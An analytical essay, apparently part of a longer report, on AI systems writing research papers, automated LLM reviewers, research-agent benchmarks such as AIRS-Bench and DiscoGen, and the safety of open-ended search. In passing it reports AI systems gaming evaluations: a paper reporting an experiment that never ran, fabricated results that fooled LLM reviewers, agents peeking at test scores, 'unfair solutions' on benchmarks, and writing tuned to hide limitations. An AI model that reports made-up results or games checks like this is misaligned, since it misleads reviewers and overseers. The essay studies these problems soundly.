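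Part of research is judging which ideas are worth pursuing and which results are worth presenting, and here people made the most important of those choices. They also checked the code before the papers went to reviewers, which the system could not do for itself, yet they missed that one paper reported an experiment that never happened. The result does show that, by early 2025, a language-model system could write a short paper good enough for workshop reviewers without anyone editing it.

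### Other claims to be first

Two start-ups made similar claims in March 2025, the same month as Sakana AI. Autoscience introduced its system, Carl, as "the first AI system to produce academically peer-reviewed research", and Intology announced that ICLR workshops had accepted papers by its system, Zochi. Yamada and colleagues place both systems among those with some human oversight. TechCrunch reported that neither company had told the conference beforehand, according to an ICLR spokesperson. It also reported that some academics objected that the companies were using unpaid reviewers for publicity.

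That May, Intology said that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had accepted a Zochi paper on getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. ACL's main conference is far more selective than a workshop, so this would be the stronger result. The company said people prepared the figures and corrected citation formatting. Outsiders can't easily check how much else people did, whereas the AI Scientist team released its code and annotated the faults in its papers.

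In their preprint, Lu and colleagues called this the first time a fully AI-generated paper had passed peer review. They don't call it a first in the published *Nature* article, but Sakana AI still does in its announcement of the article.

### Rules for AI-written papers

Conferences have mostly responded by holding human authors responsible for what they submit. ICLR's policy for its 2026 meeting, published in August 2025, allows authors to use language models but requires them to disclose it, and holds them responsible for any false statements. The organisers can reject a paper without review if its authors break these rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning also permits such tools, but does not accept a language model as an author. Under rules like these, a language model may write most of a paper if a named person discloses its use and takes responsibility for the contents.

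In October 2025, by contrast, researchers at Stanford University organised Agents4Science, an online conference that required an AI system as first author and used AI reviewers, so that people could study the results openly.

The AI Scientist team wants every AI-generated paper to carry a label, and Sakana AI watermarks its own. Yamada and colleagues are less sure when reviewers should see the label, because knowing that a machine wrote a paper could bias their judgement. The ICLR workshop organisers avoided this problem by warning reviewers about the whole pool of submissions, which works only if somebody records which papers the machine wrote.

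## 2026: The Nature paper's evidence from an automated reviewer

The workshop experiment covered only three papers. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues make a broader claim, that newer language models and more computing improve the generated papers. They support it with scores from their own Automated Reviewer, so the claim depends on how well a language model can judge a paper.

### How the Automated Reviewer works

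Shengran Hu, of Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, ran the tests of the 2026 version. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini and works in four steps:

1. A program extracts the text from the paper's PDF.
2. It tells the model to review the text for a prestigious conference and supplies the NeurIPS guidelines. The model returns an overall score from 1 to 10, scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision.
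3. The program repeats this with the same prompt until it has five reviews, which differ only because the model's output is partly random.
4. The model then acts as area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the others' opinions. It reads all five reviews and writes a meta-review with the final decision.

Combining five reviews reduces random variation, but not a bias that all five share. The reviewer doesn't search the literature, so it judges novelty from what the model learned in training. Lu and colleagues deliberately left out the code and experiment logs to give it the same information as a human reviewer. This makes the comparison with people fair, but it also means that the automated reviewer, like them, can miss problems that are visible only in the code or logs.

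### The first validation

The 2024 version of the reviewer used GPT-4o and cost $0.25 to $0.50 per review. Lu and colleagues compared it with the real decisions on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022. The model's own decisions were far too strict, rejecting 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted, so the team ignored them and counted any score of 6 or more as an acceptance. This cut wrong rejections to 39% of accepted papers but raised wrong acceptances from 4% to 31% of rejected papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too lenient, accepting 95% of the rejected papers, and the team had to raise its cut-off to 8.

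The 2024 report also states that the automated reviewer agreed with the average human score (a correlation of 0.18) better than individual reviewers agreed with each other (0.14). These figures aren't directly comparable, because an average is less noisy than a single score. If single reviewers correlate at 0.14, one reviewer's correlation with the average of three others would be about 0.21, which is higher than the automated reviewer's 0.18.

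### The 2026 figures

Both validations take their human baseline from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Lu and colleagues treat one committee's decision as correct and count how often the other matched it. The second committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers that the first accepted, and 96 of the 558 that the first rejected.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.

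| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% | 0.49 |
| 2024 version (GPT-4o) | ICLR 2022 | 65% | 31% | 39% | 0.57 |
| 2026 version (o4-mini) | ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% | 0.62 |
| 2026 version (o4-mini) | ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% | 0.67 |

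On the 2025 papers, which appeared after o4-mini's training data ended, the Automated Reviewer matched the human committee's balanced accuracy exactly. The committee rejected about half of the good papers and accepted few bad ones, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the bad papers and rejected few good ones.

Lu and colleagues also report that the automated reviewer beat people on the F1 score, which combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are right with the share of good papers it accepts. But F1 rises when a larger share of the papers is good, and the conference had accepted 44% of the 2025 set, compared with 27% of the NeurIPS sample. Accepting every paper in the 2025 set would score 0.61, not far below the machine's 0.67. With the NeurIPS mix of papers, the machine's 2025 error rates would give an F1 of about 0.51, close to the human 0.49. Lu and colleagues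 acknowledge that the different pools of papers could explain the machine's lead.

The leniency was partly a choice. In a smaller comparison of prompts, the team told o4-mini to reject whenever it was unsure. With that prompt, the model accepted 18% of the rejected papers and rejected 41% of the accepted ones, which made it about as strict as human reviewers on rejected papers and more accurate than them on accepted ones. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, so the team kept the lenient prompt. The five-review set-up they adopted scored 77% (±11 points) in this comparison but 69% in the main validation.

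### What an "accept" is worth

Anyone who uses the reviewer to find good papers needs to know how often its acceptances are right. That depends on the share of good papers in the pile. If p is that share, s the chance that the reviewer accepts a good paper and f the chance that it accepts a bad one, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | accept) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

On the 2025 papers, s is 0.83 and f is 0.52. If p is 0.32, the acceptance rate of ICLR's main conference that year, the formula gives 0.266/(0.266 + 0.354), or 43%. If only 5% of the papers are good, it gives 0.042/(0.042 + 0.494), or 8%.

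These percentages are calculated from the error rates and are not results from the *Nature* article. The calculation assumes that those rates also hold for the new set of papers and that the conference's decisions were correct. The table shows the same calculation for the human committee and the stricter prompt.

| Share of good papers | Automated Reviewer's acceptances that are right | Human committee's | o4-mini told to reject if unsure |
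|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 43% | 57% | 61% |
| 5% | 8% | 13% | 15% |

The reviewer's rejections are more useful. When 32% of the papers are good, 86% of its rejections are right, so it could serve as a first filter before people read the rest.

The error rates probably don't apply to the weakest machine-written papers. ICLR's rejected papers include many that were nearly accepted, which are easy to confuse with accepted ones. The 2026 reviewer gave most of the template-based AI Scientist's papers average scores below 3, so it can't have accepted half of them. The calculation is more relevant to future systems, whose bad papers may look as competent as a typical conference submission.

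The automated reviewer also scored the three workshop papers. With its usual prompt, it rated all three below the standard of a main conference, as the team did. After the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had favoured. That is encouraging, but picking one of the three at random would have matched the human reviewers' choice a third of the time.

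### Contamination and camera-ready copies

A language model trained on the published decisions on older papers could repeat them instead of assessing the papers, so Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer separately on papers from 2025. Balanced accuracy fell from 69% on the older papers to 66% on the 2025 papers. They conclude that any contamination had at most a minimal effect, because the reviewer still did as well as people. That seems reasonable, since the margins of error are four and three points and the drop could be due to chance.

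A second possible leak affects both sets of papers. The rejected papers in the test were original submissions, but the accepted ones were camera-ready copies, the final versions prepared after review. The team mentions a slight bias, since researchers had already used the reviewers' advice to improve the accepted papers. ICLR's camera-ready copies also normally include the authors' names and a note that the conference published the paper, whereas its submissions are anonymous. If that text stayed in, it gave the model a strong hint, but the model can't have relied on it much, or it would have scored far above 66%.

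Author names could still have helped the human-written papers. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) surveys studies in which language-model reviewers favoured well-known authors and elite institutions, and were more likely to reject identical papers under a less prestigious affiliation. A new paper by the AI Scientist has no famous authors and has not been through a round of expert advice.

### How language models judge machine-written papers

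The validation used papers by people, but the *Nature* article applies the reviewer to papers by language models. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, tested whether this difference affects a model's reviews. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had a program write 100 more on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reviewed them all and accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

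To save time, the program ran no experiments and used a language model to predict the results. The papers' findings were therefore made up, and the reviewer, which could not detect this from the text, accepted more than three-quarters of the papers.

Li and colleagues asked people to compare the 15 pairs with the largest differences in score. The participants preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the machine's paper 33% of the time. The sample is small, and choosing the largest differences makes it more likely to include reviewer errors. A second experiment is easier to interpret because the papers' content stayed the same. A language model rephrased 40% of the paragraphs in a group of human papers, and their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the acceptance threshold of 6. The reviewer also gave lower scores to human papers whose abstracts had many words about risks,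 bias and limitations.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written entirely by a language model did not especially favour papers that people had written with a model's help. But the ratings fell in a narrow range and were too high for weak papers, including some that human reviewers would have rejected. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that GPT-5-mini also overrated weak papers when it reviewed 1,441 conference papers, but agreed more closely with human reviewers on stronger ones.

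The two findings on favouritism may both be right, since a human paper with polished prose differs from a machine-written one. Leniency towards weak work is also enough to inflate the scores of a system that mostly produces weak papers. But leniency alone can't explain why the machine-written papers in Li's study outscored human papers that people thought were better.

*Prestige over merit* (2025) cites earlier evidence that language models' quality scores correlate only weakly with human judgements, and that language-model reviewers penalise authors who disclose limitations. A research system tuned to score well with such a reviewer could learn to leave limitations out of its papers.

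### Scores and release dates

For the first scaling result, Lu and colleagues ran the AI Scientist with a range of language models, from GPT-4 (2023) to models released in mid-2025. Papers by newer models scored higher. The fitted line has an R² of 0.517, so release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Each point is the average score of three papers for the template-based version, or six for the template-free one.

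The article gives a p-value below 0.00001. Getting a p-value that low at this R² would take about 30 independent observations, so the test presumably counted each paper as one. But papers by the same language model share a release date and are not independent. With about a dozen independent points, one for each model, the p-value would be a little under 0.01. The trend would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a p-value below 0.00001. The article also fits one line to both versions of the system, so the change of version could account for part of the rise.

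Scores also depend on the reviewer. The 2024 reviewer gave Claude's language-modelling papers an average of 4.05, Claude's best result in any area. The 2026 reviewer gave what appear to be the same papers 2.89, Claude's worst. But Claude scored highest and Llama lowest in all three areas under both reviewers, and the researchers had the same impression when they read the papers. The reviewer can probably tell a much better language model from a much worse one. It is less clear that a rise of half a point means better science, because newer models also write better prose, and Li's rephrasing experiment raised scores by a quarter of a point without changing the content.

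### Scores and the size of the search

The second result is that the template-free version's average scores rose with the number of nodes in its tree search, by less than one point in total. The team used Claude Sonnet 4 and tested searches of 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes, each split equally between the main experiments and the ablations. For the smaller searches, they reused saved runs of the main experiments, considered only the first few nodes and repeated the ablations, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a longer search.

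The figure's n = 30 for each budget is the number of reviews. There were six papers per budget, two for each of three ideas, and each paper was reviewed five times. Repeated reviews of one paper give little evidence of how another would have turned out. If most of the variation is between papers, the error bars are too short by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. Three ideas are also too few to show that the gain would hold for other research topics.

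A larger search could raise scores without producing better research. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah had found that this version of the system lets test results influence which experiment it chooses. If all the attempts were equally good and their test results differed only by luck, the best of two would be expected to score about 0.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 16 about 1.8. A paper based on a luckier attempt reports a more impressive result and may receive a higher review score because of it.

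Human experts could separate real improvement from luck and better prose if they scored papers from every model and budget without knowing which model or budget produced each one, had access to the code, and reran the chosen experiments on fresh data. The team read many of the papers, but the scores in both scaling results come only from the Automated Reviewer.

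## 2025–2026: Research agents and generated discovery tasks

A well-written paper can mislead both human and machine reviewers. A more reliable way to evaluate a research agent is to run its code, train a model with it and score that model on data the agent hasn't seen. Since 2025 Foerster has worked on tests of this kind in both of his jobs. At Meta, he co-authored a study of what makes research agents succeed and a benchmark called AIRS-Bench. At Oxford, he helped supervise DiscoGen, a program that generates research tasks.

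### Search policies and operators

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a research agent matter most. The 25 authors list affiliations with Meta, UCL and Örebro University in Sweden, but none with Oxford. The paper is therefore part of Foerster's work at Meta, and FLAIR has no stated role in it.

The agents in the study build up a collection of programs that all try to solve the same problem. Toledo and colleagues describe such an agent by five parts:

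- The fitness function estimates how good each program is, usually from its score on validation data.
- The selection policy picks which programs to work on next.
- The operators make new programs from existing ones.
- The operator policy decides which operator to use.
- The termination rule stops the search, for example after 24 hours.

AIDE, the coding agent that inspired the tree search in the template-free AI Scientist, has four simple operators and a simple selection policy. Draft writes the first scripts, Debug repairs a script that crashed, Improve makes exactly one measurable change, and Memory adds a summary of earlier attempts to the prompt. The selection policy is greedy, so AIDE works on the script with the best score so far.

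The researchers tried two alternatives to greedy search. Monte Carlo tree search gives extra weight to scripts it has seldom tried to improve, in case a mediocre one leads to a better one. Evolutionary search keeps a population of scripts and can merge two of them with a new operator, Crossover.

They tested the agents on MLE-bench lite, a set of 22 past competitions from the website Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. An agent wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough in the original competition. Each agent had 24 hours and one Nvidia H200 graphics chip. Most experiments used the language model DeepSeek-R1.

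AIDE's operators limited its performance more than its search policy did, and a better search policy helped only after the researchers improved the operators. The new operators give the language model other attempts that branched off from the same script, so that it tries something different. When the model repairs a bug, they also give it every earlier attempt to fix that bug. The best combination of operators and search policy won a medal in 47.7% of attempts, up from 39.6% for the previous best method.

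The software that runs the agents also affected the results. On AIRA-dojo, which the team built, AIDE's medal rate was 10.7 percentage points higher than its published rate, a larger difference than the 8.1 points gained from better operators and search. Comparing two agents can therefore be misleading if each ran on its own team's software.

AIRA-dojo also runs every agent in a container with fixed limits on time, memory and storage, which is stricter than the first AI Scientist's set-up. The agent can install any software inside the container.

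### Choosing the wrong program

An agent must choose its final program by validation score, because the test score is hidden. Toledo and colleagues calculated that the agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 points higher if they had chosen by test score. They attribute this gap to overfitting, since an agent that tries many programs against the same validation data tends to end up with one that fits those data unusually well.

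Some of the gap would exist even without overfitting, because the highest test score is partly due to luck. A better choice could therefore gain at most the 9 to 13 points, and a real agent would gain less. The template-free AI Scientist had the opposite fault, since it let test scores influence its choice.

Later comparisons also found that elaborate search doesn't always help much. *FML-bench* (2026) tested six agents on 18 research tasks, and a simple greedy agent did almost as well as the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do better when many changes would help, and broader search when few would. An agent that switched to broader search whenever it stopped improving beat all six. The study found no significant link between the diversity of an agent's attempts and its final result, which makes it less certain that AIRA's operators work by encouraging variety.

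A newer language model doesn't always help much either. *MARS* (2026) reports that on one set of MLE-bench tasks, AIDE won a medal in 15.6% of attempts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The difference is within the margins of error.

### AIRS-Bench

Kaggle competitions mostly test engineering skill. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a test of research, with 20 tasks taken from 17 machine-learning papers. All 37 authors list Meta as an affiliation. Two of the five joint first authors, Alisia Lupidi and Thomas Simon Foster, also list Oxford, as does Foerster. The paper doesn't list FLAIR as an affiliation.

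Each task consists of a problem, a dataset and a measure of success. In one task, the agent must predict how closely related in meaning two sentences from the SICK dataset are. The measure is the rank correlation between its predictions and people's ratings, and the best published result is 0.854. The other tasks include predicting the properties of molecules, answering questions, writing code and forecasting time series.

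The agent receives training data and test inputs but no starting code. It has 24 hours on one H200 chip to develop a method, train a model and submit predictions. The researchers convert the results to a common scale on which 0 is the weakest valid solution and 1 is the best published human result.

Agents beat the published result on four of the 20 tasks and fell short on the rest. The agents used language models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and several open-weight models. Much stronger models were already available when the paper came out in February 2026.

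A month later, *AIRA_2* (2026) reported large gains on some of the tasks. On one code-generation task, the new agent averaged 0.231 and beat the best published result of 0.187 in all three runs. An earlier greedy agent running on GPT-5 had averaged 0.002. On a code-retrieval task, the new agent averaged 0.504, still below the published result of 0.611.

Some of the highest scores may not be genuine. AIRS-Bench's datasets are public, and agents may download extra data and pretrained models, although Lupidi and colleagues call the benchmark uncontaminated. In at least one run, the new agent got every answer right on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. *AIRA_2* notes in its results table that perfect scores are "usually due to unfair solutions".

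Researchers still use the benchmark. The experiments in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), published in August, are based on it.

### DiscoGen and algorithm discovery agents

In AIRS-Bench, the agent develops a method for one dataset and is judged on test examples from the same dataset. This tests whether it can build a good model, but not whether it has found an algorithm that works on other datasets. The benchmark's 20 tasks are also too few to train agents on, because the agents would soon overfit to them.

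*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2026) presented DiscoGen as a solution to both problems. DiscoGen generates tasks for algorithm discovery agents, which are language-model agents that write, test and improve machine-learning algorithms. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul.

Oxford led this project, and 15 of the 20 authors list the university as an affiliation. Alexander Goldie of FLAIR and WhiRL designed DiscoGen, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper. Foerster, Whiteson and Roberta Raileanu of UCL shared supervision equally. Edan Toledo, the first-named author of the Meta study, helped design DiscoGen.

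In DiscoGen, the agent runs the outer loop. A third loop, around the outer one, can improve the agent based on how well its algorithms performed.

A short configuration file with seven parts defines each task:

| Part | What it sets | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The area of machine learning and its basic code | Reinforcement learning in which the agent learns from its own current behaviour |
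| Editable modules | The components that the agent must write | Loss function and network |
| Meta-train datasets | The problems on which it may run experiments | Ant, Freeway |
| Meta-test datasets | The hidden problems used to judge its algorithm | Pusher, Craftax |
| Backend | The variant of the basic code | Recurrent network |
| Evaluation type | Final score, or the energy or time needed to reach a set share of the standard algorithm's score | Final score |
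| Initialisation | Whether the editable files start empty or contain the standard algorithm | Empty |

In the example, the agent must write a loss function and a network, and can test them on a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) and a simplified Atari game (Freeway). It receives a description of each file's required inputs and outputs, but no working code for either. The optimiser, the training loop and the other modules are fixed.

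After the agent finishes, DiscoGen uses the agent's loss function and network to train new policies for a robot arm (Pusher) and for FLAIR's survival game Craftax. An algorithm that relies on something peculiar to Ant or Freeway is likely to do badly in these environments.

DiscoGen creates the code for the meta-test datasets only after the agent stops working. It then rebuilds every file except the editable modules, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with the scoring code or the training loop. But the agent's own code still runs during the test and could in principle interfere with it.

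### Counting the tasks

The paper gives a formula for the number of tasks in a domain. If a domain has m modules, d datasets and b backends, the number is

N = 2 · 3 · b · (2^m − 1) · (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1).

The 2 and the 3 stand for the two initialisations and the three evaluation types. Each module is either editable or fixed, which gives 2^m combinations, minus the one in which the agent has nothing to write. Each dataset can go into meta-train, go into meta-test or stay unused, which gives 3^d combinations. The formula then subtracts the 2^d combinations without a meta-train dataset and the 2^d without a meta-test dataset. It adds 1 back because both subtractions remove the combination with neither.

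Image classification has 4 modules, 9 datasets and 1 backend. The modules give 15 combinations (2⁴ − 1) and the datasets give 18,660 (3⁹ − 2¹⁰ + 1), so there are 2 · 3 · 1 · 15 · 18,660 = 1,679,400 tasks.

DiscoGen covers 14 domains, with about 99.3 billion tasks in total. This table shows six of them:

| Domain | Modules | Datasets | Backends | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 6 | 17 | 2 | 97,431,783,120 |
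| Single-agent reinforcement learning, as in the example | 6 | 13 | 3 | 1,789,383,960 |
| Image classification | 4 | 9 | 1 | 1,679,400 |
| Language modelling | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4,200 |
| Unsupervised environment design | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2,100 |
| Greenhouse-gas prediction | 2 | 4 | 1 | 900 |

Multi-agent reinforcement learning accounts for 98% of the tasks, mainly because it has 17 datasets and each additional dataset nearly triples the number of tasks. Eleven of the 17 are variants of one combat game based on StarCraft. Two tasks may differ only in whether one of these variants is in meta-train or meta-test.

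The 99 billion figure is therefore a poor measure of how much variety an agent would encounter. The 14 domains have only 60 modules in total, so there are about 60 kinds of component to invent, though an agent may have to invent several that work together. Goldie and colleagues recommend first choosing a domain, with equal probability, and then a task within it, so that the largest domain doesn't dominate the sample.

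They also ranked three language models and the standard algorithm on each task. The average rank correlation between tasks was about 0.4, which they take as a sign that the tasks test different things. But a ranking of only four can easily change by chance.

### DiscoBench

For evaluation, the researchers selected a fixed set of just over 70 tasks, called DiscoBench. Each module in each domain has a task in which the agent must write only that module. Most domains also have a task in which it must write all the modules.

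They tested the open-weight language models DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral's Devstral 2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. All three ran in the same simple agent, MLGym, which takes one action at a time and sees the result before choosing the next. The agent had up to 24 hours and 80 actions per task, or 100 if it had to write every module, and attempted each task three times. A run counted as a success if the final code worked, even if the algorithm performed poorly.

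The researchers compared the algorithms by Elo rating, the system used in chess. If two competitors have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)) of their contests. Each contest here compares two algorithms' scores on the same dataset. The baseline is each domain's standard human-written algorithm. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Competitor | Successful runs | Meta-train rating | Meta-test rating |
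|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written baseline | – | 1129 [1109–1150] | 1144 [1120–1166] |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 [1013–1049] | 998 [974–1016] |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 [928–969] | 928 [909–951] |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 [871–914] | 931 [911–955] |

By the formula, the baseline should beat DeepSeek on about 70% of the meta-test datasets and each of the other two models on about 77%. The baselines are well-known algorithms that are often not the best available for the dataset, and the agents were free to implement the same algorithms.

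Many runs failed because of syntax errors. In others, the code worked only on the meta-train datasets, often because the agent had written their array sizes into the program. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 71.3% when writing one module to 40.5% when writing all of them together, and GPT-OSS's fell from 59.5% to 17.8%.

In a separate test on eight domains, DeepSeek succeeded in 92.4% of runs when the files already contained the standard algorithm and in 75.4% when they were empty. Algorithms that started from the standard version often stayed close to it, so giving the agent working code seems to make it more reliable but less inventive.

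Agents did sometimes beat the baseline. The researchers describe in detail two algorithms that they picked by hand because they did unusually well on the meta-test datasets. One is a loss function for language models. It borrows a technique from face recognition that trains the network to score the right answer above the others by an extra margin. It also contains one term that discourages confident predictions and another that encourages them, which is an unusual combination. The other algorithm is a network for simplified Atari games that processes the screen in two ways at once and combines the results.

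### Why the hidden datasets matter

Because failed runs can affect the ratings, the researchers repeated most of the single-module tasks until each model had three working algorithms. These ratings show more clearly how good an algorithm is when it works:

| Competitor | Meta-train rating | Meta-test rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written baseline | 1080 [1050–1112] | 1153 [1122–1187] |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1049 [1026–1074] | 998 [976–1020] |
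| Devstral 2 | 986 [960–1014] | 954 [928–982] |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 885 [850–917] | 894 [867–924] |

On the datasets it had worked with, DeepSeek scored 31 points below the baseline. At that gap the baseline should win about 54% of the time, and the confidence intervals overlap. On the hidden datasets the gap was 155 points, and the baseline should win 71% of the time. Without the hidden datasets, DeepSeek would have looked almost as good as the human-written algorithms.

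FLAIR's evolved algorithms often had the same weakness. An agent that keeps the version with the best score on the meta-train datasets will keep some changes that help only on those datasets. The baselines have an advantage here because researchers have already used them on many problems.

The hidden datasets test generalisation better when they differ more from the datasets the agent works with. In image classification, one meta-train dataset is CIFAR-10, and the meta-test datasets include a corrupted version of it and one with unequal numbers of images per class. In a domain on detecting speech from brain signals, the agent works with recordings of someone listening to three chapters of Sherlock Holmes. The hidden data come from the same person listening to four more, so an algorithm could pass the test without working for anyone else.

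The agent might also guess which datasets are hidden. The single-agent reinforcement-learning tasks use two of DiscoGen's four MinAtar games for meta-training and the other two for meta-testing. A language model trained on text about MinAtar could design its algorithm for all four. Goldie and colleagues plan a private version of DiscoBench with undisclosed datasets, which would make such guesses harder.

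### Tuning a prompt on 1 to 30 tasks

DiscoGen is mainly meant for improving agents, and the researchers tried this in a limited way by tuning an agent's prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted a task, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote DeepSeek's instructions based on its scores on the meta-train and meta-test datasets. The researchers repeated this for 30 rounds, with 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks spread across them.

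They then tested the four resulting prompts on DiscoBench. Ten domains were familiar, meaning they could have supplied practice tasks. The other four were held out: multi-agent reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning from recorded data, predicting traffic movements, and neural cellular automata (grids of cells that update by a learned rule).

| Practice tasks | Familiar domains, meta-train | Familiar domains, meta-test | Held-out domains, meta-test |
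|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 [931–980] | 965 [940–990] | 983 [954–1011] |
| 5 | 1063 [1038–1087] | 978 [955–1002] | 994 [966–1022] |
| 10 | 935 [911–961] | 991 [967–1014] | 1000 [973–1028] |
| 30 | 1047 [1023–1071] | 1067 [1042–1093] | 1024 [995–1052] |

On familiar domains, the meta-test rating rose from 965 with one practice task to 1067 with 30, so the 30-task prompt should beat the one-task prompt about 64% of the time. The confidence intervals don't overlap. On held-out domains, the rating rose only from 983 to 1024, which corresponds to a 56% win rate. Those intervals overlap, so the gain could be due to chance.

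The meta-train ratings show no such trend. The five-task prompt looks best on them, but it came third on the hidden datasets in both groups of domains.

The improvement on familiar domains is also uncertain, because the researchers report only one tuned prompt for each number of tasks. The confidence intervals account for variation in the evaluation but not for luck in producing the prompt, so a second attempt with 30 tasks might have gone worse.

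The one-task prompt was also a weak comparison. Its practice task used the games Breakout and Freeway, and the prompt contains a lot of advice specific to them, including target scores and network sizes. This advice doesn't help an agent design an image classifier or forecast greenhouse gases, and the agent may waste actions following it. Some of the gain from more tasks may therefore come from removing irrelevant advice rather than from learning how to do research. The ratings also compare the tuned prompts only with one another, so they don't show how much any of them improved on the original prompt.

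### What the DiscoBench results leave out

DiscoBench's published results cover only three open-weight models. Goldie and colleagues chose them because of limited resources and because other researchers can rerun them. They used Claude to rewrite prompts but not as the discovery agent, and they didn't test the strongest closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the best agents of 2026 can do.

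Newer closed models would probably fail less often, since Claude Opus 4.8 handled the engineering well in the evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues. It is less clear whether these models' algorithms would also perform better on hidden datasets, because the Opus agents still chose their experiments poorly.

All three models also ran in the same agent. The Meta study found that an agent's operators and software could greatly change its results even with the same language model. An agent that searched many programs in parallel might do better on DiscoBench than MLGym did, but it might also overfit more to the meta-train datasets because it would compare more candidates on them.

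The experiments measured only final scores, although DiscoGen can also use energy or time as objectives. The project took about 35,000 hours on H200 chips, including development. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $70,000, compared with about $1,600 for language-model fees. The researchers confirmed that many of the domains run on cheaper consumer hardware.

Prompt tuning changes only an agent's instructions. The researchers suggest also using DiscoGen tasks to train the language model's weights, as developers already do with mathematics and programming problems. They also propose choosing tasks that are hard but still learnable, as in environment design, and letting agents rebuild their own software. They cite *Hyperagents*, a March 2026 paper co-authored by Foerster, for an example of such self-modifying agents. If this training works, it would make agents better at AI research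 in general, which could speed up progress in AI capabilities.

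## Can open-ended systems be made safe?

If research agents learn to rebuild their own software, as DiscoGen's designers propose, their makers will find it increasingly hard to predict what the agents will produce. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether anyone can make an open-ended search safe without losing what makes it useful. They did the work at Uber's AI laboratory, four years before Clune helped supervise The AI Scientist.

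### The argument from creativity and control

Their reasoning rests on three premises:

1. Open-ended search is useful because it finds things that nobody could have specified beforehand. For many years most AI researchers didn't see the potential of deep neural networks, so a search limited to the ideas they favoured would have missed it.
2. Safety requires foresight. Designers can prevent a harm only if they have some idea of what the system will do.
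3. The designer of an open-ended search influences its products only indirectly, through incentives and surroundings, and small changes to either can have large effects much later.

It seems to follow that controlling the search tightly enough to make its products safe will also make it less creative. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to make biological weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and who may read the results, and progress suffers badly. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim the tension is unavoidable, and they offer few confident recommendations.

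They explain the indirect influence by separating what the experimenter wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Suppose someone had used biological evolution to try to create a beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction. The humans it produced want food and sex, which used to help them survive and reproduce, but they also use birth control and overeat until they are ill. Rewarding high regret led to a harmless version of the same problem when it produced endless T-junctions.

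Ecoffet and colleagues also see a benefit in these gaps. Much of what people value, such as justice and intellectual life, exists because humans departed from the incentive evolution gave them. An agent that could question its goal might be safer than one permanently bound to a slightly wrong goal. But AI designers are in evolution's position in this comparison, and humans now use contraceptives to avoid the reproduction that evolution favored. Whether people would welcome an AI system's departures from its incentives depends on the values it happened to acquire. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the prospects would be better if moral realism were true, because agents might then reason their way to the same morality as people. Moral realism is the view that ethical claims can be objectively correct, and philosophers still dispute it.

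### Does control always cost creativity?

The first premise is nearly true by definition, because novelty is one of Hughes and colleagues' two conditions for open-endedness. But that doesn't mean every restriction makes a search less inventive.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that evolves code, shows that restricting a search can lead to more discoveries. Its researchers were looking for large cap sets, which are sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. They noticed an unexpected symmetry in some of the best programs and restricted the search to solutions that had it. Alex Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that the narrower search quickly led to the largest improvement in twenty years to the known lower bound. The researchers imposed this restriction for efficiency, not safety.

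The evidence on indirect influence is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in about 30 generations. Attempts to intervene in whole ecosystems have gone much worse. "Killer bees" came from an effort to increase honey production, and the cane toads released in Australia did great damage without reducing the pests they were meant to eat. Ecoffet and colleagues see these cases as a reason for humility. The cases also differ in that breeders inspect every generation and choose the parents, while nobody selects toads after their release. An open-ended search may therefore be easier to control if people select for the trait they care about throughout the run.

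### Surprising ideas, limited actions

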